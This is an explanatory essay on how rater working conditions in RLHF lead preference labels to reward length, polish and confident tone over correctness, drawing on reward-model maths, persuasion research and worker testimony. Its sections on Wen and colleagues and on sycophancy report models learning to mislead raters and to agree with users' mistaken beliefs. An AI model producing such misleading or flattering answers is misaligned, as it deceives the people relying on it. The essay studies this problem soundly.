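# How labelling conditions lead preference raters to reward length, polish and confidence over correctness

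## How preference labels are made and what a surface cue is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it because no program can compute whether a cover letter is good or an explanation is clear, but a person can usually say which of two versions is better. When a program can check the answer, as with code that has to pass tests, developers now often train on the results of that check instead. The raters who make these judgments may be crowdworkers, contractors, specialists or volunteers. Someone else sets their deadlines, pay and instructions, which affect how much they find out about an answer before choosing.

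### Collecting a label

A preference label records that a rater judged one answer better than another to the same prompt. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn, they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one to continue the conversation. They also marked how strong their preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons marked weakest and weighted the rest equally, so the remaining data did not distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. The instructions told workers that lying isn't helpful, but Anthropic did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, even though they could have found the error by clicking the link.

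Later projects require more of raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three to five raters. The raters scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), or marked neither answer as valid, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. They could search the web but could not consult a language model. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

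Rating scales vary. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert compares a five-point scale with a tie in the middle to an eight-point scale that has no tie and so forces the rater to favour one response. He adds that almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Six labelling conditions could affect whether a rater notices an error: the time allowed, the pay, the rater's expertise, the wording of the instructions, the tools available, and whether the rater judges a whole answer, its individual sentences or its separate qualities. The Anthropic and NVIDIA projects differ in several of these conditions, so comparing the two datasets could not isolate the effect of any one.

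### From labels to a score

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the answer's score. Developers fit it to preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

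The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either response. If A scores 1 point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, so if 73% of raters choose A, the fitted gap is about 1 whether they chose it because it was correct or because it looked correct.

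The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting version.

### Surface cues

A surface cue is a feature of an answer that a rater can see without checking the content, such as length, formatting, fluency or a confident tone. Suppose the prompt asks whether 221 is prime. One answer is: "No, it is 13 times 17." The other is: "221 is certainly prime. It is enough to test the primes up to its square root, which is just under 15. 221 is odd, its digits add up to 5, it does not end in 0 or 5, and dividing it by 7 or 11 leaves a remainder, so no factor exists." The second answer is longer and more confident, but it is wrong because it leaves out the test for 13.

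The second answer is wrong because its proof skips 13. But it is longer and better laid out, it names a correct method, and every step it gives is true. A rater who multiplies 13 by 17 will choose the short answer, while one who judges by appearance will find several cues that favour the long one.

A longer answer may explain more, so a preference for longer answers is not by itself an error, and raw figures on length are hard to interpret. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that always picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of the human labels in WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open questions. The excess over 50% could be a bias, or the longer answers could have been better slightly more often. *JudgmentBench* (2026), where raters compared outputs built to differ in quality, associates about 66% of the raters' advantage over chance with length. It does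 not call that a bias, because the better outputs also tended to be longer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in human preference data, too weak to separate chosen from rejected answers.

Treating raters' entire preference for longer answers as error can make reward models worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work on two techniques that weaken the link between length and reward. Both lowered the reward models' overall accuracy, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

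### Accuracy and the cue effect

Accuracy is the share of judgments that match a known right answer. Measuring it requires items for which someone has already established the right answer, for instance by running tests on a program or by letting several careful readers work without a time limit.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured it by showing raters one answer at a time to questions about a long passage. In one of their set-ups, on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the rate rose from 41.0% before to 65.1% after. The model's overall correctness barely improved. The false positive rate needs to be read alongside raters' accuracy, because a rater who rejected every answer would have a rate of zero.

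The cue effect is how much a surface cue shifts raters' choices when the correctness of the answers is held fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests for this effect in reward models. For each school mathematics problem, it uses a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of about the same length, and a correct answer padded to more than twice as many words. A scorer unaffected by length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. An older reward model favoured the padded version and several newer ones penalised it, so a cue effect can go in either direction. The paper did not test people, but human raters could judge the same three answers.

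Accuracy and the cue effect can change independently. In this example, each of 200 pairs has one right and one wrong answer. The right answer is longer in 100 pairs, and the wrong answer is longer in the other 100. The numbers below are invented.

| Raters | Correct choices when the right answer is longer | Correct choices when the wrong answer is longer | Accuracy | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
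| Group 1 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% | 40 points |
| Group 2 | 95 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 75% | 40 points |
| Group 3 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0 points |

The cue effect is the difference between the two columns of correct choices. Group 2 is more accurate than Group 1, but in both groups making an answer the longer one raises its chance of being chosen by 40 percentage points. Length has no effect on Group 3, which makes as many mistakes as Group 1. An experiment that reported only accuracy would show an improvement over Group 1 in Group 2 but not in Group 3. In log-odds, the scale on which a Bradley-Terry reward model learns, the effect of length is larger in Group 2 than in Group 1 (about 2.7 against 1.8).

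The mix of items can also inflate raters' accuracy. If the longer answer were correct in 180 of the 200 pairs, Group 1 would score 76% without anyone judging differently. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of reliance on length unless the test includes enough pairs in which the longer answer is wrong.

### Agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same label. Researchers usually correct it for chance with a statistic such as kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two raters agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

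Kappa measures agreement between raters and does not depend on which answer is correct. If three raters always pick the longer answer in ten pairs, and the longer answer is wrong in six of them, the raters agree every time and their kappa is 1, but their accuracy is 40%.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers whether model outputs contained factual errors. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.64, which the researchers call good. In a follow-up experiment with a similar set-up, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found when they read the answers carefully themselves, and they missed more errors when the answer had an assertive tone.

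Agreement figures also depend on how a project filters its labels. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for the NVIDIA data, weighted so that large disagreements count more. They calculate it after keeping only the three labels per pair that agree best and discarding pairs where even those three differ widely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series. Raters there scored each answer separately instead of choosing between two, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. Neither kappa measures how often the raters were right.

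### Why a shared lean survives many labels

Raters sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button. If these errors are independent, collecting more labels per pair helps. For example, if each rater picks the right answer with probability 70%, a majority of five raters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of fifteen about 95%. But on the pairs where the wrong answer is longer, each rater in Group 1 is right only 40% of the time. A majority of five is then right about 32% of the time and a majority of fifteen about 21%, so the extra labels make the dataset more consistent but less correct.

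Many datasets have only one label per pair, but a reward model similarly averages across prompts. Rating mistakes that favour long answers as often as short ones leave no pattern tied to length. If raters lean towards longer answers across many prompts, however, the reward model fits their labels better by scoring longer answers higher.

Experiments with artificial noise mostly support the first half of this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models get worse gradually as the share of random labels grows, with larger losses on reasoning and hard chat questions. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that mislabelling at its human raters' rate of 5–10% did little harm in most games but considerable harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

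Random error still weakens the preferences recorded in the data. If a quarter of all labels flip at random, a true preference of 80% appears as 65%. The better answer is still preferred, but the score gap that fits the labels shrinks from about 1.4 to 0.6, and collecting more labels with the same error rate does not restore it. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used language models to simulate raters and identified random flips as the main cause of over-optimisation, the point at which selecting for still higher reward stops improving the answers.

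In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a formal result for a bias that raters share, in this case a preference for answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They exclude sampling noise by assuming that the reward model learns from the exact preference probabilities of the whole rater population. If those probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry form, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the raters' average log-odds favour agreeing answers over correcting ones. Even unlimited data therefore does not remove the bias, and training against the reward can amplify it. The algebra requires only a yes-or-no property of an answer, so "longer than 300 words" could replace "agrees with the user".

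*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a simple formula for how working conditions bias preference labels. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under some condition, and that condition shifts their probability of choosing answer A by δ, the overall probability moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.12 in favour of A. In the paper's idealised model of training, the odds of producing A rather than B then grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty on drift. At λ = 0.1, they more than triple. The paper is about distressed raters and offers no data, so these numbers are only illustrations, but the same arithmetic applies to a time limit or pay rate that makes raters rely on a surface cue.

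Raters on one project often share a vendor, a schedule and a set of instructions, so a labelling condition that biases one rater is likely to bias many of them the same way. Quality control based on agreement will not catch this shared bias. Suppose five raters see the two answers about 221 and four of them choose the long proof. A filter that keeps the three most similar labels will discard the label from the fifth rater, who multiplied 13 by 17 and chose the correct answer.

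## Why a rater may judge by appearance instead of checking

Raters who choose the long proof that 221 is prime may have different reasons. One could have checked it by multiplying 13 by 17 but earned more by moving on to the next pair. Another does not know what makes a number prime and would have chosen the same answer after ten minutes of checking. A third noticed the mistake but thought the task was to choose the answer that explained its method better. All three give the same preference label, but their reasons are effort, competence and interpretation, which call for different remedies. Paying for correct labels may persuade the rater who is saving effort to check, but it cannot help the one who does not know what a prime is. The third rater will keep rewarding good explanations until someone makes clear that correctness comes first.

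Pay and audits affect whether checking is worth the effort. Expertise mainly affects competence, but it also saves effort, because a specialist may spot in seconds an error that a layperson would need an hour to find. The wording of the instructions affects how the rater interprets the task. Tools can affect effort or competence. A search engine shortens a check that the rater could have done anyway, while running a program may reveal a fault that the rater would never have found by reading the code. If the time limit is shorter than a check takes, even a willing expert has to go by appearance; if it is longer, the rater can still decide whether to check. Judging an answer sentence by sentence can show the rater that correctness matters and where to look for errors. It also adds work, so a rater who earns a flat fee per answer may check each sentence less carefully.

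### When checking does not pay

A simple model shows when a rater who cares only about money will check. Suppose a developer audits a fraction a of the labels and deducts L dollars for each error found. Checking raises the rater's chance of being right by g and takes t hours, and an hour of the rater's time is worth w dollars. The rater checks when

$$a \times L \times g > w \times t$$

The left side is the average deduction that checking avoids, and the right side is the value of the time it takes.

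As a made-up example, suppose a developer audits 5% of items and deducts $2 per error found. A rater is right 65% of the time when going by surface cues and 90% of the time when checking. Checking saves the rater an average of 0.05 × $2 × 0.25 = $0.025 per item, which is 6 seconds' pay at $15 an hour. If a proper check takes six minutes, it costs $1.50 of the rater's time, sixty times what it saves.

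Auditing every item would raise the gain to $0.50, which still covers only two minutes of the rater's time. With 5% audits, the developer would have to deduct $120 per error, a full day's wages at this rate, to make a six-minute check worthwhile. A tool that cut the check to a few seconds would make it worthwhile without changing pay or audits.

Raters may also care about being right. If a rater would give up 50 cents to avoid a mistake, whether or not anyone finds it, checking is worth another 12.5 cents per item to them. That justifies 30 more seconds of checking, five times what the audit justifies but still far short of six minutes.

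What a rater's time is worth depends on how they are paid. A rater paid per item could spend the time a check takes earning the next fee, so raising the fee for all items can make checking less attractive. But if raters can lose the job over errors, higher pay also gives them more to lose. A rater paid by the hour with no quota loses no money by checking, so a small penalty might be enough to make them check, though checking is still tiring.

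The gain g also depends on how often appearances mislead. The 65% accuracy fits raters who choose the longer answer 80% of the time when that answer is wrong in a quarter of pairs. If the longer answer were wrong in only 5% of pairs, raters with the same habit would be right 77% of the time, and checking would be worth about 3 seconds instead of 6. Raters have less reason to check when misleading answers are rare, so they are more likely to miss the few that appear.

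### From effort to labels

This example covers only pairs in which the longer answer is wrong. It assumes that raters who check choose the longer answer 10% of the time and raters who do not check choose it 80% of the time. If 20% of raters check, the share of labels that favour the wrong answer is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 80% = 66%. The table gives the results for other proportions of raters who check. The log-odds are the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's score under the Bradley-Terry formula. The cue-effect column assumes that checkers are right 90% of the time whichever answer is longer.

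| Raters who check | Labels for the longer, wrong answer | Log-odds for the wrong answer | Majority of three raters wrong | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | +1.39 | 90% | 60 points |
| 20% | 66% | +0.66 | 73% | 48 points |
| 60% | 38% | −0.49 | 32% | 24 points |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 | 3% | 0 points |

Most labels on these pairs go to the wrong answer until about 43% of raters check. A modest change in pay or in the effort of checking could therefore change which answer the reward model scores higher, even if many raters still judge by appearance.

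In this example, accuracy rises as the cue effect falls because raters who check ignore length completely. A rater who checks some claims and judges the rest by length would still show a cue effect.

The model also assumes that the auditor knows the right answer. Suppose the developer instead compares each label with the majority of three other raters, who all go by length without checking. That majority is wrong on 90% of these pairs. A rater who goes by length will match it on 74% of the pairs, while a rater who checks will match it on only 18%. Checking would then take the rater more time and reduce their pay.

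### Experiments on persuasion

Psychologists have studied a similar choice in people who read persuasive messages. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguishes systematic processing, in which readers work through the arguments to judge whether they support the conclusion, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as trusting experts. Heuristics take less effort but are less reliable, so Chaiken expects people to use them when saving effort matters more to them than accuracy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning about effort and benefit to people who accept an AI's wrong answers.

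In Chaiken's first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which a university administrator either praised undergraduates or called them immature. He then gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss that proposal at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one. The students who expected to discuss the proposal they read about spent longer reading. Six arguments changed their opinions more than two did, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference. For the other students, the number of arguments made no significant difference, but likability did. On a 15-point scale, they moved 2.59 points towards the administrator's position when he was likable and 1.18 points when he was unlikable.

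This pattern fits the effort explanation, but in Chaiken's experiment, expecting a discussion did not significantly change the effect of the arguments (p = 0.24) or of likability (p = 0.25). Her second experiment gives better evidence. Eighty students in Toronto read about a plan to change the university's terms, with either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one from a likable speaker. Among students who thought the change would not come before 1985, opinions moved 4.68 points for the likable speaker and 2.18 for the unlikable one. Among those who thought it could come in 1981, opinions moved slightly more for the unlikable speaker's five arguments (3.73 against 2.78). The two groups' responses differed significantly, but the difference within the second group was not significant.

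Later experiments also varied the quality of the arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that argument quality had more influence when the topic affected readers personally, and the source's expertise had more influence when it did not. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes*, report the same pattern for advertisements and the people who endorse the product. In Chaiken and Maheswaran's *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing* (1994), readers who thought their task was unimportant relied entirely on the source's credibility, even when the arguments were clearly weak. The effort model leaves out the bias named in that title, where a rater may spend six minutes on an ambiguous proof and still read it too charitably because of its confident tone.

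Unlike likability and credibility, which belong to the source, length is a feature of the text. Petty (2020) suggests that people who are not thinking hard may count items of information instead of weighing them. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984 with messages of three or nine arguments. Readers who appeared to be using simple rules agreed more with the nine-argument messages. A rater who counts reasons would prefer the long proof about 221, which lists several, to the short answer, which gives one.

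Chaiken's first experiment complicates this account, because the students who responded to the number of arguments were the more involved ones. She did not vary the quality of the arguments, and six good arguments may be better than two. So closer attention does not necessarily make a long answer less attractive. The long proof about 221 contains several true steps, and a rater who verifies three of them and stops may trust the proof more than a rater who only glanced at it.

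The theory has had mixed results. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes earlier tests of whether involvement makes people process messages without bias as having "somewhat unstable results". Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) dispute that there are two separate routes to persuasion and propose a single one. The effort model does not depend on this dispute, because it assumes only that people use information that is easy to get when getting better information takes more effort than it is worth to them.

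A more serious problem with applying these experiments to labelling is that argument quality differs from correctness. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports that Petty and Cacioppo's materials mixed an argument's strength with its valence. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, explain that strength concerns how probable a policy's effect is, and valence concerns how desirable that effect is. Readers can therefore favour a "high-quality" argument because they want the effect it describes, without having checked whether the argument is true.

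The readers' situation also differed from a rater's. They were students forming their own opinions about campus matters, and they read one message instead of comparing pair after pair. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want to hold correct attitudes, but note that attitudes cannot be correct "in any absolute sense". Raters can submit a label without believing it, and the question they are judging often has a right answer. The experimenters raised the stakes by making the topic personally relevant, so their results do not show whether a fine or a bonus would have the same effect.

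### Satisficing in surveys

Survey research is closer to labelling in that respondents also work through a series of questions and choose from fixed options. Researchers call it satisficing when a respondent gives an answer that is good enough instead of working out the best one. The respondent may pick the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give the same rating to quite different things. According to *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions*, satisficing theory predicts more of this when respondents are less able or less motivated, and when the question is harder.

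Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, tested the theory on survey data. As the theory predicts, satisficing was more common among respondents with less cognitive sophistication. It was not more common among those who cared less about the topic, so the data support the role of ability better than that of motivation. People who care little about a topic may still answer conscientiously, and a rater who is bored by a prompt may too.

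*Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* includes people who are more like paid raters. Half of the respondents it recruited through a paid survey website had college degrees, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to survey formats that probably differed in difficulty. The finding in the title is a warning for labelling projects, because a rater who takes the same shortcut every time will look reliable.

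Some shortcuts do more damage than others. A rater who always picks the answer on the left adds only random error if the project shuffles the order of the answers. Always picking the longer answer takes no more work, but shuffling doesn't remove the resulting bias because the rater favours the longer answer wherever it appears. Survey experiments on the order of options can show that respondents are saving effort, but not which cue the same people would use to choose between two long texts.

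### When the rater cannot tell

If a rater is no more accurate after checking than before, g is zero and no deduction makes checking worthwhile. The rater may still spend a long time on the answer, so long working times do not prove that checking succeeded. Petty and Cacioppo likewise argue that even highly motivated readers may have to rely on simple cues if they lack the ability to evaluate a persuasive message. They compare these readers to students in a multiple-choice exam who do not know the material and guess from the position of the answers. Students who did not bother to think about the question might guess the same way. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) count both time and knowledge as part of ability, so a short deadline can leave even an expert unable to evaluate an answer.

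An experiment on length comes closest to testing this. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, asked psychology students to list facts about environmental preservation and things they had done related to it. They divided 120 students into three groups by the length of these lists. One or two weeks later, each student read an interview with a graduate student who gave three arguments against preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and either long (about 160 words on average) or short (71 to 83 words). The long and short versions contained essentially the same information, and students in a pretest had rated the two about equally strong.

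Students who had listed few facts and actions were about 1.5 points less favourable to preservation on a 15-point scale after the long version than after the short one. For those who had listed many, the difference was about 0.1 points, and they responded to the strength of the arguments instead. This fits the competence explanation, but the test of whether the effect of length differed between the three groups was not significant. Wood and colleagues also measured students' knowledge instead of assigning it, and the list of actions predicted opinion change better than the list of facts. Students who had done more for the environment may have cared more about it, so motivation could explain their results.

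Wood and colleagues asked the students afterwards how strong, convincing, fair and carefully considered the message was. Students with short lists rated the weak arguments about 4 points lower than the strong ones, much as the other students did, even though the strong arguments had not persuaded them more. Perhaps they could tell the arguments apart but did so only when asked directly about quality. They may instead have used another cue, since the strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal* and one weak argument relied on a friend's father. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent incompetence of preference raters comes from the question they are asked.

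### When the rater answers a different question

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering a survey question into four stages: respondents interpret the question, recall relevant beliefs, form a judgment and then choose a response. A rater asked which of two answers is "better" also has to interpret the question, because "better" could mean more accurate, more complete, easier to follow or more useful to the person who asked. If the rater takes it to mean easier to follow but the developer wanted the more accurate answer, the rater can do every later stage carefully and still produce a label the developer would call wrong.

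A preference for longer answers may be a preference for information. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) showed 30 people a picture with two descriptions and asked which they preferred. Some descriptions were long because they included more details of the picture, and others because they expressed a short description in more words. When descriptions were matched in length, people preferred the more detailed ones. They could check a detail by glancing at the picture. With answers to factual questions, the same preference could lead a rater to reward false details, because checking them takes much more work. Instructions to put correctness first would clarify what the rater should look for, but would not make it easier to find.

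A bonus for correct labels gives raters a reason to work harder, but it also shows them that the developer wants correctness. If accuracy rises after the bonus is introduced, the raters may have been saving effort before, or they may have misunderstood the task. An experiment can separate these explanations by telling two groups of raters that correctness comes first and offering the bonus to only one group.

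Researchers can also help separate the explanations by asking raters whether each answer is correct, as well as which one they prefer. A rater who marks the long proof as wrong and still prefers it is judging something other than correctness. If the rater marks it as right, the researcher can offer a bonus and plenty of time for a second attempt. A rater who then notices that the test for 13 is missing was probably saving effort the first time, while one who still misses it needs help or more expertise. The question about correctness may itself prompt raters to check, so the researcher also needs a comparison group that only states a preference.

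## The conditions raters work under, from documents and testimony

Researchers who collect their own preference labels usually describe how they did it. For commercial rating work, most public information comes from leaked instructions, interviews with workers and a union survey. Leaked instructions are good evidence of what a company asked raters to do, but not of what the raters did. Workers can describe what happened on one project but rarely know how typical it was. Many speak anonymously because they fear losing their jobs or have signed confidentiality agreements, which makes their accounts harder to check.

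### Protocols that developers published

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI tried to fix a problem from an earlier project, in which raters liked a model's summaries but the researchers thought them poor. The researchers gave raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, commented regularly on each rater's work and kept comparing raters' choices with their own. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Checking a summary also took little effort, since a rater could compare it with the original post.

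For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. During training, a rater could therefore notice a false claim in a useful answer and still choose that answer while following the instructions.

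Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom in the 2022 project described earlier, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Its researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons, well below OpenAI's 77%. The looser instructions may not explain the gap, because OpenAI's raters were comparing summaries and Anthropic's were comparing replies in open conversation. NVIDIA's 2025 protocol was stricter than Anthropic's, with its written justifications, web searches and required qualifications.

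The researchers in these papers could know their raters, but commercial projects can be much larger. OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). A developer may also get its raters through several companies. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, links Google and Microsoft to 15 data-work vendors each. Two people rating answers for the same developer may therefore have different employers, pay and training.

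### Minutes per task

The shortest reported deadlines come from Google's chatbot work in 2023. Anonymous raters told Insider that they had between 60 seconds and several minutes to choose the better of two answers. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reports that some said they guessed because they had no time to research technical subjects they did not know. One said that a 60-second task required three hours of research.

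Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers for the vendor Appen, made a similar complaint under his own name. He told The Register that raters could get two minutes for something that would take 15 minutes to verify, according to Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023). *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation, gives both accounts some support. It cites internal documents with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

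The shortest time allowed was three minutes, which may be plenty for checking an answer like the product of 13 and 17. But six contract workers told Bloomberg that they also had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Stackhouse added that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews.

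The broadest account of time pressure is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July that year and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because of the time limit, and 33% did so every week. Skipping a task keeps a rushed guess out of the data if the next rater has more time.

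These percentages don't show how common the problem is across the industry. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and the survey form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, listed supporting worker organisations among its aims. People with complaints had more reason to fill it in. The respondents also included content moderators, writers and other data workers who may never have compared two answers.

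### What happens when a rater runs over

In an interview for the union survey, a worker at the vendor Telus said that someone who spends ten minutes on a task with a five-minute limit is paid for only five. The worker's example was checking a long video for rule violations, but the same policy would affect anyone checking an answer. At $15 an hour, the rater would earn $1.25 for those ten minutes, half the normal rate.

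A former worker at Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, said that tasks on some projects had a maximum time, such as an hour, after which they expired and paid nothing. At $15 an hour, a rater who still doubts a claim after 58 minutes risks losing the whole $15 by looking it up, so submitting a guess is safer. The same worker recalled projects with an average target of five minutes that included essay-length texts to read, grade and comment on.

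Specialists on better-known platforms report similar pressure. In 2026, the Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications expert, identified by the pseudonym Victoria, who had worked on a project for a leading AI lab. She said the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled at about the same time, and her work fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. Other raters took new tasks within seconds, so anyone who spent longer on one task risked missing the next.

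Scarce work does not always discourage checking, because a rater with no other task available loses no money by using all the time allowed for the current one. In the union survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they received pay when no tasks were available.

### What the instructions leave unchecked

A rater may also skip a check because the instructions do not require it. Under the Bard guidelines that Bloomberg obtained, raters were to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, relying on what they already knew or a quick web search. For ratings of helpfulness, in which accuracy was one of several considerations, the guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

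In one example in the guidelines, a model asked who Michael Jackson was dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines treated the error as minor because the question was only about who he was, which seems a sensible use of a rater's time. In another example, about the dose of a blood pressure drug, one wrong number could matter more than the rest of the answer. Raters have to notice an error before they can decide whether it is minor. If one rater misses a wrong date and another forgives it, their ratings look the same.

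Google replied that some of the workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities instead. That is plausible, and a recent OpenAI project divides the work similarly. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe hundreds of contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, they summarise what the user wanted, then score several replies from one to seven. The project's goals include less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language.

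Raters on Project Lily do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The project reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, over three times the $14 that some Bard raters earned in 2023, but higher pay does not make raters check facts if nobody asks them to. The site infers that other teams probably evaluate accuracy. If OpenAI keeps style and accuracy ratings separate, a style rating that ignores facts works as intended. If it treats the one-to-seven score as a measure of overall quality, a polished wrong answer could score well even when every rater follows the instructions.

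Raters also complain that instructions are unclear. An anonymous Project Lily reviewer said the guidelines keep changing and are often contradictory. Victoria described constantly shifting rubrics in 2026, and team leaders who told workers in their profiles not to message them. Alba reported that in 2023 Bard raters could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. Raters in any of these positions would have had more trouble deciding what "better" meant than OpenAI's raters in 2020, who had a chat room.

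In the union survey, 50% of respondents called the standards for remaining in good standing somewhat unclear, and 36% called them very unclear. One fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of bad or unusable work.

### Google's skip rule

The clearest documented change in rating conditions required raters at the vendor GlobalLogic, who were evaluating Google's Bard successor, Gemini, to rate answers outside their expertise. TechCrunch reported the new internal guidance in December 2024, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reproduces the old and new wording. Previously, raters were to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge and had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", adding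 a note that they did not know the field.

Raters could still skip a task if it was missing much of the information or contained harmful material that required a consent form. One anonymous contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone better able to judge it. Google said that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. A spokesperson added that the change should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

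Google's defence depends on how it uses the note. Non-specialists can often understand only the organisation and tone of a specialist answer. Suppose a rater without medical training compares two answers about drug interactions and finds one much easier to follow. The rating is useful if Google records it as a judgment of clarity and has a pharmacist judge the drug advice. If Google uses it as an ordinary preference label, the reward model will learn that the clearer answer is better, whether or not its advice is safe.

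The old rule had weaknesses too. It relied on raters to recognise when they lacked the knowledge to judge an answer, and someone who does not know what a prime is may not realise that they cannot check the proof about 221. Difficult prompts could also have ended up with few labels if few specialists were available. The new rule avoids that shortage by accepting ratings from people who may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct.

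Projects that hire specialists do not always use their knowledge. A worker with a doctorate told the union researchers that their employer had recruited biologists and then, except on one task, given them the same work as people without advanced degrees. An Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down, and that managers put doing more tasks ahead of resolving an appeal. A specialist in that situation may do better by giving the answer a non-specialist reviewer expects.

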